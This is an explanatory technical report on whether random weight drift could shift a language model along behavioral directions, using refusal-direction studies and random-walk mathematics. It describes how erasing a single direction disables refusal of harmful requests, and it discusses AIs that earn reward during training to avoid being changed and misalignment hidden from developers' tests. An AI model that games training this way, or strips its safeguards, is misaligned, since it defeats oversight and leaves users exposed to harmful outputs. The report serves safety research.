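# Low-dimensional behavioral directions and whether random drift can hit them

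## What a behavioral direction is and why random drift might miss it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next. If those weights changed bit by bit, without anyone intending it, would the network competently pursue different ends, or would it only work worse? This question has become more tractable since researchers found that they can turn some behaviors up or down, most famously the refusal of harmful requests, by pushing a model's internal state along a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a change in the ends a model pursues also requires movement along such a direction, then the chance that drift would cause one depends largely on how likely an unplanned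 change is to go that way.

Unplanned changes could come from faulty hardware, rounding, or noisy retraining. Karamat and Saif (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, list hardware degradation and cosmic radiation among the causes of bit flips, in which a binary digit of a stored weight silently changes value. Rounding is usually deliberate, but nobody chooses the error it leaves on each weight. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that store most of their weights at 4.25 bits each. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that faulty processors can introduce numerically small errors into a training run and lead it to different weights and behavior, often while the usual measure of training progress looks normal.

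Random drift is the sum of many small changes that nobody chose and which favor no outcome. The simplest mathematical model of it is an isotropic perturbation, a random change that favors no direction, such as independent Gaussian noise added to every weight.

### Vectors, norms and projection

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Changing the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

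Most experiments on behavioral directions intervene on activations in the residual stream. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a list of numbers up through the stack, and each layer reads from this list and adds its own result to it. This running sum is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The additive design makes the experiments easy, because if an experimenter adds numbers halfway up the stack, later layers take them in just as they would the output of an earlier layer.

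A vector is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a toy residual stream is three numbers wide and holds the activation h = (2, 1, 2). The norm of h is its length, √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. A direction is a vector of norm 1, so it specifies only where an arrow points. The vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction because 0.6² + 0.8² + 0² = 1. The projection of h onto u is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2. So h extends 2 units along u, and the rest of h is at right angles to u.

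Adding (3, 4, 0) to h moves the activation 5 units along u, while adding (0, 0, 5) does not move it along u at all, even though both changes have norm 5. If some behavior depended only on the position along u, the first change would alter it a great deal and the second would have no effect. For random drift, the main question is how large its projection onto u is compared with its total size.

In real networks, the direction of activations seems to matter more than their magnitude. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured eighteen open models and found that behavior follows direction and not magnitude. This is partly because these models rescale the residual stream at every layer, which limits how much information its magnitude can carry.

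### Finding a direction and steering with it

The standard way to find a behavioral direction is difference in means. One runs the model on a set of prompts that have some property and a set that lack it, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the toy example, suppose the average is (4, 5, 2) over harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) over harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Its norm, 5, is the distance between the two averages, and dividing by 5 gives the direction u from before. The third number is zero because it has the same average in both sets. Features that vary between prompts but are unrelated to harm, such as topic, also largely cancel if both sets contain a similar mix of them. Otherwise, the vector includes that difference too.

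Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They obtained a candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in behavior. The published direction therefore came from a small search, which matters when comparing it with a random vector that went through no selection.

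Steering adds such a vector to the activations while the model runs. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector from only a pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream at one layer. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added to the older model GPT-2-XL at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the original behavior returns when the vector is removed.

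Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of α with a vector for an "evil" trait. At α = 0.5 a model gives slightly less ethical advice but stays largely helpful, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content. So it matters how far drift moves a model along a direction, not just whether it does. Subtracting an activation's whole projection onto a direction u erases that direction from the activation. In the example here, h = (2, 1, 2) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose projection onto u is zero.

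The technique is less dependable than the best examples suggest. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, note that the usual kind of steering vector shifts behavior the wrong way on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this unreliability to the averaging step. Steering works better when the differences for individual examples point the same way as their mean, but for some behaviors they scatter. A direction that separates two sets of prompts also may not control what the model does with them. For the question of drift, a direction counts as behavioral only if pushing along it changes behavior.

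### Activation space and weight space

Steering happens in activation space, while the drift described above happens in weight space, which has far more dimensions. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide, but the smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and the larger has 116.8 billion. Even if a behavior corresponds to one direction out of thousands in the residual stream, we can't infer from that alone how many directions in weight space would produce it.

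The two spaces are connected because a layer computes its output largely by multiplying vectors of activations by matrices of weights. If a matrix W changes by a small amount ΔW, its output for the activation h changes by ΔW times h, which shifts the activations passed to the rest of the network. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change inside one common type of layer. For small changes, the formulas match except for a single term, which can be recovered by steering at a later point in the layer. But they also proved that steering and retraining can express different functions, so the match is only approximate.

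A fixed steering vector gives every prompt the same push. The push from a weight change, ΔW times h, depends on h, so the same weight change can move the model forward along a direction on one prompt and backward on another. A change of motive would need pushes that agree over a wide range of prompts, which a steering vector guarantees but a random weight change might not produce.

Researchers also define directions in weight space. *AsFT* (2025) subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights after. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the directions in which a small change to the weights most changes the model's output on safety-related prompts. It shows mathematically that if the training signal for safety is concentrated in a few dimensions of activation space, then the sensitive directions in weight space are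 also few relative to its billions of dimensions, though their absolute number could still be large.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A change to a model's weights may leave its answers the same, or so similar that no test in use detects a difference.

It may also damage the model, either broadly, as when grammar and arithmetic get worse together, or in a single safeguard. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies a case of the second kind, in which a model loses its safety behavior after a handful of further training steps on harmless data. The model then complies with requests it used to refuse. But the harmful goal comes from the user, so compliance alone is not evidence that the model has acquired a goal of its own.

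The remaining possibility is a coherent shift, in which a model stays competent but pursues or values something different across many situations. This excludes a model that mixes threats into garbled text, because it is no longer competent, and a model that has changed its answer to only one question, because the change is too narrow. To show a coherent shift, an experiment has to measure general ability and find the same change on largely unrelated prompts, and a refusal rate does neither.

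A direction to which the model reacts strongly doesn't necessarily lead to a coherent shift, since high sensitivity can mean that the model is easy to disturb. Azizi and colleagues looked for the components of a steering vector to which behavior is most sensitive, and steering along those components reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the setup. In a further experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), pushing either way along the same components disrupted control.

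Hardware engineers classify outcomes differently. *PHOENIX* (2026) lists no effect, silent data corruption, and outright failure such as a crash. Silent data corruption would cover both a model that has become slightly worse at algebra and one that has acquired new aims. The measurements in this literature do not distinguish these cases either. For example, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tracks spikes in the training loss and lasting divergence of the weights, which show that a model has changed but not how it now behaves.

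### Two rival answers

One answer is that random drift will almost never produce a coherent shift in behavior. Such a shift needs movement along one or a few directions, and a change with no preferred direction spreads across so many that very little of it lies along those few.

The opposing view is that drift will produce a coherent shift if it continues long enough. Every small change has some projection onto the behavioral directions, and these projections can add up until behavior switches.

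Springer and colleagues discuss a related dispute about ordinary retraining and the loss of safety behavior. They first prove a version of the reassuring answer, that a random step in n dimensions puts only about d/n of its squared length into any given set of d dimensions. They then argue that this result does not apply to real retraining. Its first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task can bend the path toward them, and under the paper's assumptions the damage then grows at first with the fourth power of training time. This argument relies on the accumulated effect of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step toward a goal. Random drift has no goal, so the argument does not carry over to it.

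Other measurements also suggest that retraining is a poor model of isotropic change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further training moved those weights 2.9 times as far along that direction as along a baseline of 1,000 random directions. Noisy retraining therefore combines structured change with random drift.

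Nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and enough code to run them. Outside researchers cannot add a vector to a model's residual stream or noise to its weights if they can reach it only through a chat window. Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Guda's largest had about 120 billion. Hardly any of the experiments were designed to test drift. The researchers wanted to control models, break safeguards or measure robustness, and often used random vectors only as a baseline. The conclusions about drift in this report are therefore inferences from their results, and the researchers mostly do not draw these inferences themselves.

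## How far a random walk moves along one fixed direction

A random change to a network is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given behavioral direction, but a large enough change can still move the network far along that direction. The two rival answers about drift rest on these two facts, which both follow from a few lines of algebra. Let u be the fixed direction and d the number of dimensions. The examples use d = 4,096, the residual-stream width of several popular open models with seven or eight billion weights.

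### The case for missing

If a random vector of norm 1 is equally likely to point in any direction, the squares of its d coordinates all have the same average. They sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. We can choose the axes so that u lies along the first one. The vector's projection onto u is then its first coordinate, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Because both vectors have norm 1, this projection is also the cosine of the angle between them. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/64 (0.016) in size, which puts the angle within about 1 degree of a right angle.

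Larger cosines are extremely rare, because the projection follows a bell curve almost exactly. A cosine of 0.1 is still a poor match, but it lies 6.4 standard deviations from the mean. The chance that a random vector exceeds it in either direction along u is below 2 in 10 billion. For a cosine of 0.5, the chance is below 1 in 10²⁵⁰.

If a behavior depends on k perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, a random vector's projection onto them has k/d of the vector's squared length on average, so its length is typically about √(k/d) of the vector's. Springer and colleagues give the same result for random steps in weight space, stated in terms of squared length. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto ten directions has about 5% of the vector's length, and a projection with half the length requires 1,024 directions, a quarter of the total.

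Having many possible directions to match brings random drift only a little closer to any of them. There could be thousands of possible motives, each with its own direction, and a shift along any of them would count as coherent. The best match among 10,000 scattered candidates is about four standard deviations out, a cosine of roughly 0.06. A million candidates raise that to only about 0.08, and reaching 0.1 would take some seven billion. However the candidates are arranged, the chance that the best of 10,000 exceeds 0.07 is at most 10,000 times the chance for a single one, which comes to less than 8%.

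All of this assumes isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and C is its covariance matrix (the table of how its coordinates vary together), the expected share of its squared length along u is uᵀCu divided by the sum of C's diagonal entries, which can be far above or below 1/d. The figure of 1/64 therefore depends on the assumption that the source of the noise has nothing to do with the behavior.

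### The case for hitting

Steering experiments change behavior by moving activations an absolute distance along a direction. A cosine is a ratio and doesn't give that distance, so we also need to know how far drift goes along the direction.

Suppose each step of a random walk adds an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation s to every coordinate. The step's projection onto a unit vector u is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry of u. Because the variances of independent numbers add and the squared entries of u sum to 1, the projection has variance s². One step therefore moves the walk along u by about s, regardless of the number of dimensions d. After T steps, the variance along u is s²T and the standard deviation is s√T. The total distance from the start is about s√(dT), because all d coordinates contribute to it.

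The change along the fixed direction divided by the total change is again 1/√d, so the case for missing and the case for hitting don't contradict each other. In the case for missing, the total size of the change is fixed, so adding dimensions leaves less of it along the fixed direction. In the case for hitting, the change per coordinate is fixed, so the total change is larger in a bigger network. Rounding errors and hardware faults act on individual weights, which fits the second case better.

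Now suppose that a behavior switches once the projection reaches a threshold of 10s. To find the chance that this has happened by step T, we can use the reflection principle. Once a walk reaches the threshold, its next movements are as likely to go up as down, so each path that touches the threshold and ends above it has a mirror image that touches it and ends below. The chance of having ever crossed is therefore twice the chance of ending above. After 100 steps the spread is 10s, a walk ends above the threshold with chance 0.16, and it has crossed with chance 0.32. After 10,000 steps the spread is 100s and the chance of having crossed is 0.92. (The principle is exact for continuous motion. A walk in discrete steps skips over a few crossings, which lowers the 0.32 to about 0.29 and hardly affects the 0.92.)

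By then the walk has also moved about 64 times as far in all the other directions combined. It is about 640s from its start after 100 steps and about 6,400s after 10,000 steps. For drift in the 20.9 billion weights of the smaller gpt-oss model, the ratio would be about 145,000.

The dispute is therefore about the effect of the sideways movement. If a model stops being competent at a total distance of 640s from where it began, the walk takes 100 steps to get there and has the 0.32 chance of crossing the threshold on the way. At half that distance, the walk takes only 25 steps and the chance is under 0.05. At a fifth of it, the walk takes four steps and the chance is less than one in a million. In general, drift has a fair chance of changing the behavior before the model stops being competent only if the model can tolerate a total change about √d times as large as the threshold.

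But most of the movement perpendicular to u may be harmless. If competence depends on only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the damaging movement is only ten times the movement along u, and the model stays competent much longer. The algebra doesn't determine how many dimensions matter, so we have to measure how much noise real models tolerate.

### Crossing a threshold and finding a small target

Given unlimited time, a free walk is certain to cross any threshold along u, because its projection onto u is a one-dimensional walk, which eventually reaches every level. With the threshold at 10s, half of all walks cross within about 250 steps, but one in a hundred still hasn't crossed after 600,000, and the average waiting time is infinite.

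Drift will not necessarily produce every possible change, such as a coherent new motive, even given unlimited time. In 1921 George Pólya studied a walker on a regular grid who moves to a randomly chosen neighboring point at each step. He proved that the walker is certain to return to the starting point in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more. In three dimensions the chance of ever returning is about 34%, and it falls further as dimensions are added.

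A similar rule gives the chance that a random walk starting outside a small ball ever reaches it. If the steps are treated as very small, the chance in d dimensions, where d is at least three, is (ball radius ÷ starting distance from the ball's center) raised to the power d − 2. If the walk starts two radii from the center, the chance is 1/2 in three dimensions, 1/256 in ten, and about 1 in 10¹²³² in 4,096.

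Whether drift is bound to cause a coherent shift therefore depends on the shape of the region it must reach. If the shift requires only that the projection onto u be large enough, the region fills half of the space and the walk will eventually reach it. If several projections must be large at once, the walk takes longer but still reaches the region eventually. With ten perpendicular directions, the chance that the walk is past all ten thresholds at a given time approaches 1 in 1,024 as the walk continues. If the shift instead requires three or more projections to be close to particular values, the walk may never reach the region.

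Competence probably adds requirements of this stricter kind. A model that has drifted past the threshold counts as coherently changed only if it still writes, reasons and remembers well, so its position must stay within bounds in every direction that matters for those abilities. The target is then a narrow tube that runs along u, and the walk starts inside it. If at least three directions matter for those abilities, a free walk eventually leaves the tube for good, and it may or may not pass the threshold before then.

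### Many small steps and one large one

The sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The end points of T steps of size s per coordinate therefore have the same distribution as those of one step of size s√T. For example, adding noise of size 0.01 to every weight once is statistically equivalent to adding noise of size 0.0001 in 10,000 separate steps. This lets an experimenter test accumulated drift with a single large random perturbation instead of waiting for a model to drift.

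A walk's end point does not show whether the walk crossed a threshold earlier and came back. By the reflection principle, walks that cross and come back are as numerous as walks that end beyond the threshold, so the end points reveal only half of the walks that crossed. This hardly matters if the behavior switches back when the walk does, but it would matter if the changed model took an action that couldn't be undone.

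The equivalence also fails if something happens between the steps, such as further training or a test that removes bad versions. It also requires many small disturbances. The sum of many small rounding errors is close to Gaussian even if the individual errors are not. But a bit flip in the exponent of a stored weight can multiply that weight by an enormous factor, so its effect does not resemble a sum of small steps.

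A network that seems to be moving steadily along one direction may only be drifting at random. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed random walks with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They proved that in a long walk through very many dimensions, about 60% of the variance lies along a single direction and 95% within twelve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions traced the smooth curves their formula predicts. The dominant direction differs from walk to walk and can be identified only afterwards, while a direction u chosen in advance still gets just 1/d of the variance on average.

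### A walk with a pull back toward its start

If something corrects the model as it drifts, the standard description is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process rather than a free walk. Each random step comes with a pull back toward the center, proportional to the distance from it. *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles* (Grebenkov, 2014) describes the physical version, a jittering particle held by a spring-like force. In one dimension the equation is dX = −θX dt + σ dW, where θ is the strength of the pull, σ the strength of the noise and dW a random increment. The variance settles at σ²/(2θ), where the pull offsets the noise, instead of growing forever.

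In discrete steps, the process first shrinks the current position by a fraction α and then adds noise of size s. If v is the settled variance, it must satisfy v = (1 − α)²v + s², because the next step has to leave it unchanged. Solving for v gives s²/(α(2 − α)). With the threshold again at 10s, the strength of the pull makes a huge difference:

| Pull per step (α) | Settled spread along u | Chance of being beyond 10s at a late moment |
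|---|---|---|
| 0 (free walk) | none, grows without limit | approaches 1 in 2 |
| 0.01 | 7.1s | 8 in 100 |
| 0.05 | 3.2s | 9 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.3s | 7 in a million |
| 0.2 | 1.7s | 1 in a billion |

The walk still crosses eventually, since each long stretch of time gives it another chance, but the wait grows roughly as exp(r²/2), where r is the threshold divided by the spread. At α = 0.1, the first crossing takes on the order of 200,000 steps on average, whereas half of all free walks cross within about 250.

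A pull is much less effective at keeping the model near its starting point than at limiting its movement along one direction. With α = 0.1, the spread in each coordinate settles at about 2.3s, so in 4,096 dimensions the total distance settles at about 64 × 2.3s, or 147s. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a high-dimensional pulled walk first moves outward as if there were no pull, then wanders around a sphere of fixed radius. In the limit of infinitely many dimensions, it never returns to the center. *Mean first exit times of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes in high-dimensional spaces* (2022) compares how long free and pulled processes stay inside a ball of fixed radius. In two dimensions the pulled process stays much longer, but in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions the two left at almost the same time.

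This asymmetry supports the view that random drift would miss the behavioral direction. A moderate pull toward the original model can make it very rare for the walk to pass a threshold along u, while barely delaying its exit from a small ball around that model. If the model loses competence once its total distance from the original exceeds a small limit, it will do so long before its motives change.

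Many real models may have no pull counteracting the drift. Bit flips in a deployed model's weights accumulate until somebody reloads a clean copy, which removes them all at once. Continued training does counteract drift, but only in directions where a change makes the model worse on the training objective.

### A walk in which only the incompetent versions disappear

Suppose developers test the model only for competence after every step and go back to the last good version whenever it fails. If movement along u doesn't affect the test results, the surviving steps are as random along u as those of a free walk, so after 10,000 of them the model has the same 0.92 chance of having crossed the threshold at 10s. The tests also limit damaging movement in other directions. Of the three models of drift, this one is the most favorable to a coherent shift, but it requires that a model's goals can change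 while its competence stays the same.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training does not favor one goal over another among the most capable AIs. A sufficiently capable AI that knows it is in training will earn as much reward as it can, whatever it wants, because otherwise training would change it. An AI that wants paperclips therefore behaves the same way during training as one that wants something else, and gets the same reward. Training can still improve capability. The essay describes the most capable agents as occupying a part of the space of possible weights with "goals as a free parameter". A footnote allows for some bias, for example toward goals with short descriptions.

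The essay is about which agent will be selected by training, not about noise in finished weights, so applying it to drift requires further assumptions. It is also about AIs that understand their situation and plan around it. In a model that doesn't, a change of goals would often show up in its behavior during training, and training would correct the change.

Even for very capable systems, the argument shows at most that equally competent agents with other goals exist somewhere in weight space. It doesn't show that a model could change into one of them through small steps while staying competent throughout. If the models in between are confused or half-broken, developers who discard failures would stop the drift there. This looks like the weakest part of applying the argument to drift, since a random walk, unlike a training algorithm, has nothing to guide it across such a gap.

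*orthogonality is expensive* raises a more basic objection, which it credits to the writer Beren. A system general enough to pursue any goal equally well would take a prohibitive amount of resources to build, so real systems save effort by specializing. The clean separation of goals and intelligence that is commonly assumed for advanced AI is therefore one end of a range of trade-offs, not the default. If the same weights encode both a model's abilities and its goals, a change of goal also reduces some of its competence, and the tests would detect part of the drift along u after all.

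Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss a related idea, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. The argument, borrowed from thermodynamics, is that alignment is a very specific configuration, like a warm pot in a cold room, and disorderly change tends to destroy such configurations. But they point out that misalignment that stays hidden from developers is also very specific. For drift to lead from alignment to hidden misalignment, there must be some asymmetry between them. For instance, far more goals might be compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. They know of no test of that claim.

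Clymer and colleagues simulated how selection could slow drift, using 10,000 agents that each had their own probability of drifting and chance of detection. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because developers soon caught and removed the agents that drifted quickly. Misalignment built up much faster when fewer of the initial agents drifted very slowly. In a small experiment, they also trained two language models further and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. LLaMA-70B hardly drifted, while misalignment in gpt-4o-mini rose and then fell, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. Overall, Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either inaccurate or unproblematic.

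There is firmer evidence that networks contain some directions along which they can drift freely. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo studied small networks that keep learning after they have mastered a task. Many settings of the weights solve the task equally well, and these form a surface in weight space. When the weights move off the surface, performance suffers and learning pulls them back, as in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Movement along the surface doesn't affect performance, so it accumulates like an unconstrained random walk.

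Most of the noise in these networks comes from learning. Even an input feature that the network has learned to ignore disturbs the weights slightly whenever it appears together with a relevant one. In a simple one-layer network, the resulting drift grows with the cube of the learning rate and in proportion to the number of irrelevant dimensions. This noise from learning was stronger in some directions along the surface than in others, but when Pashakhanloo added independent Gaussian noise to the weights instead, the noise spread evenly over those directions.

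None of the drift in these studies was a coherent shift. In one experiment, a network with ten hidden units had to output a position on a ring. Over millions of updates, its units changed which positions they responded to, yet its output stayed almost perfect. For drift of this kind to change a language model's aims, the directions that training leaves free would have to affect behavior that training doesn't measure. The mathematical results also cover only small linear networks, which have nothing like motives.

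The study does point to a problem with measuring drift along a fixed direction u. If a network's internal code rotates over time, the direction that controlled a behavior at the start may no longer control it later. The size of the projection onto the old direction would then not show whether the behavior had changed.

### From noise in the weights to a push on the activations

The walks above could take place in activation space or in weight space. The two are linked because adding random noise E to a layer's weight matrix shifts the layer's output activations by Ex, where x is the input.

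Let the entries of the weight noise E be independent zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Each coordinate of Ex is a sum of these entries weighted by the entries of x, so its standard deviation is σ times the norm of x. The coordinates are also independent, so for any single input, weight noise adds an isotropic random vector to the layer's output. With σ = 0.001 and an input of norm 64, this vector's component along u has a typical size of 0.064, and its norm over 4,096 output dimensions is about 4.1.

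Part of this push is the same for every input. If μ is the average activation over all inputs, then Ex = Eμ + E(x − μ). The shared part, Eμ, works like a random steering vector built into the weights. The other part, E(x − μ), varies from input to input and averages to zero.

Over many random draws of E, the correlation between the pushes that two inputs receive along u equals the cosine between their activations. Suppose μ has norm 8 and the two activations each deviate from it by 6, in directions perpendicular to μ and to each other. Both activations then have norm 10, and the cosine between them is 0.64. Noise pushes both inputs the same way along u in about 72% of draws. This share rises to 86% at a cosine of 0.9 and is 50% for unrelated activations, whose cosine is 0.

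The shared push also shows why the arguments for missing and hitting are compatible in weight space. Its projection onto u is uᵀEμ, which depends only on the component of E along the matrix uμᵀ. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, so the typical cosine between random noise and uμᵀ is only 1/4,096. But the push along u is about σ times the norm of μ, however many entries the matrix has.

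A real model has noise in many matrices at once. Their effects add up approximately like the steps of a random walk, so 100 independent, equally strong effects typically move the activations ten times as far along u as one does. This approximation becomes inaccurate with stronger noise, because each layer also receives distorted inputs from earlier layers. Adding one random vector to the activations reproduces only the part of the disturbance that is the same across prompts. It omits the part that moves the activations in different directions for different prompts, which can make the model less competent without giving it a consistent new goal.

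## The single direction that controls refusal

The evidence that a single direction controls a behavior is strongest for refusal, so refusal is a natural test of how small a target random drift would have to hit. Arditi and colleagues first made the claim about refusal after finding such a direction in each of thirteen models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families.

### Erasing the direction and adding it

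The search for each model's most effective difference-in-means vector excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only block the words that open a refusal, such as "I cannot". The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

The first test erased each activation's projection onto the refusal direction, at every layer and token, while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to find the direction. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Erasing the direction cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1%. This rate only counts answers containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a separate model also classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The share classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

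In the second test, they added the full difference vector at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered such requests now refused them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that information about yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing the direction lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all thirteen models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When a question assumed that the government was hiding alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered version suggested reasons for the secrecy.

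The two versions of Llama-3 8B gave nearly identical answers to ordinary requests, and preliminary tests found no change in the model's personality. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the altered Llama-3 70B still explained that there is none. Nothing in these tests suggests that the models' aims changed when they lost the safeguard.

### What necessary and sufficient mean here

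Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because erasing it largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. These claims are about interventions on particular models and prompts, and they don't imply that the direction is unique, since other vectors could pass the same tests.

The direction is not always necessary for refusal. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), Llama-2 70B with the direction erased complied with 63% of the harmful requests in another benchmark. With its default system prompt, it complied with only 4%. Qwen 72B complied with nearly 80% either way. The Llama-2 prompt contains explicit safety rules, but giving the same prompt to two smaller Qwen models made little difference. So at least in the Llama-2 models, something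 other than this direction can also stop a harmful answer.

Whether the direction is enough to cause refusal depends on the rest of the network. Arditi and colleagues also ran harmful prompts through four base models, which had not yet been trained for chat. The activations already had a high cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction, although base models do not refuse such requests by default. Chat training apparently connected an existing signal to a new response. Drift in the weights could weaken that connection, and so change refusal, without moving the activations along the direction.

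It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and note that it could represent a concept such as harm or danger.

### How far a random push would have to go

The tests of erasing and adding the refusal direction compare altered models with unaltered ones, not with models altered along a random direction. But we can use geometry to estimate how a random direction would compare. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured the cosine between activations and the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0.34 for harmful reference prompts and 0.03 for benign ones.

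Erasing a random direction would have almost no effect on refusal. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64 with both the refusal direction and the activation. Erasing it therefore changes the activation's projection onto the refusal direction by about 1/4,096 of the activation's length. For a harmful prompt, this change is less than a thousandth of the projection.

Drift adds a push to the activations, so the closer comparison is with steering. Refusal plausibly depends on the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction, because these models rescale their activations at every layer. Let c be that cosine before the push, and let g be the cosine between the push and the refusal direction. A random push is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so the highest cosine it can produce at any strength is about √(c² + g²). Increasing the strength beyond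 that point dilutes the original activation and moves the cosine closer to g.

To raise a benign prompt's cosine with the refusal direction from 0.03 to 0.34, a push would need a cosine of about 0.34 with that direction, which is 22 standard deviations from the mean. In the same study, the hazardous-knowledge questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the time had cosines of only 0.11 to 0.12. Even reaching that level would take a push about seven standard deviations from the mean, and a random push has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of being that far out.

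A push does not need to be in a particular direction to lower the cosine. A random push three times as long as the activation would lower a cosine of 0.34 to about 0.11, which may partly explain why large random vectors can weaken refusal. These estimates apply to one layer of one model. In Qwen3-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues used small samples and found cosines near zero for all the hazardous questions, so the same calculation would not be reliable there.

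A random change to the prompt also left refusal mostly intact. Arditi and colleagues appended random strings to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B, and the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction stayed high. A string of the same length that they had optimized to defeat refusal lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions. They tested only one model and one optimized string, but the difference between the random and optimized strings is what the geometry predicts.

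Even a push exactly along the refusal direction has side effects. Subtracting the difference vector stopped refusal in Llama-3 8B as effectively as erasing the direction, but it raised the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 0.195 to 0.441 on its own typical answers. Erasure raised it only to 0.213. Subtraction at least roughly doubled this loss in all thirteen models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that it moves harmless prompts, which already have a small projection onto the refusal direction, far outside the range the model normally handles. A random push with the same projection onto that direction would typically be 64 times as long as the difference vector.

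### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights. These kinds included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified advice, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

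The directions for different categories differ by more than measurement noise. When Joad and colleagues repeated the extraction with other prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines above 0.95. Across categories in Gemma-2-9B, the cosines ranged from 0.92 (for hate speech and help with crimes) to −0.06 (for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous).

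Most of these directions are close together, though, by the standards of a space with thousands of dimensions. The average cosine over all 55 pairs is 0.55, far above the level for random directions. A common way to measure how many dimensions a set of directions effectively fills is to divide the square of the number of directions by the sum of all their squared cosines. This gives the number of directions if they are all perpendicular, 1 if they are identical, and 121/49.6, or about 2.4, for these eleven.

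Steering with any of the eleven directions also had much the same effect. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse roughly nine in ten or more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. This agreement is partly trivial, because any vector that makes a model refuse everything produces the same refusal rates. At medium strength, all eleven produced refusal rates between 91% and 99% on harmful prompts, but the rates on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions differ in how strongly they act at a given vector length, but as the strength increases, they all raise refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, with broadly similar tradeoff curves between the two.

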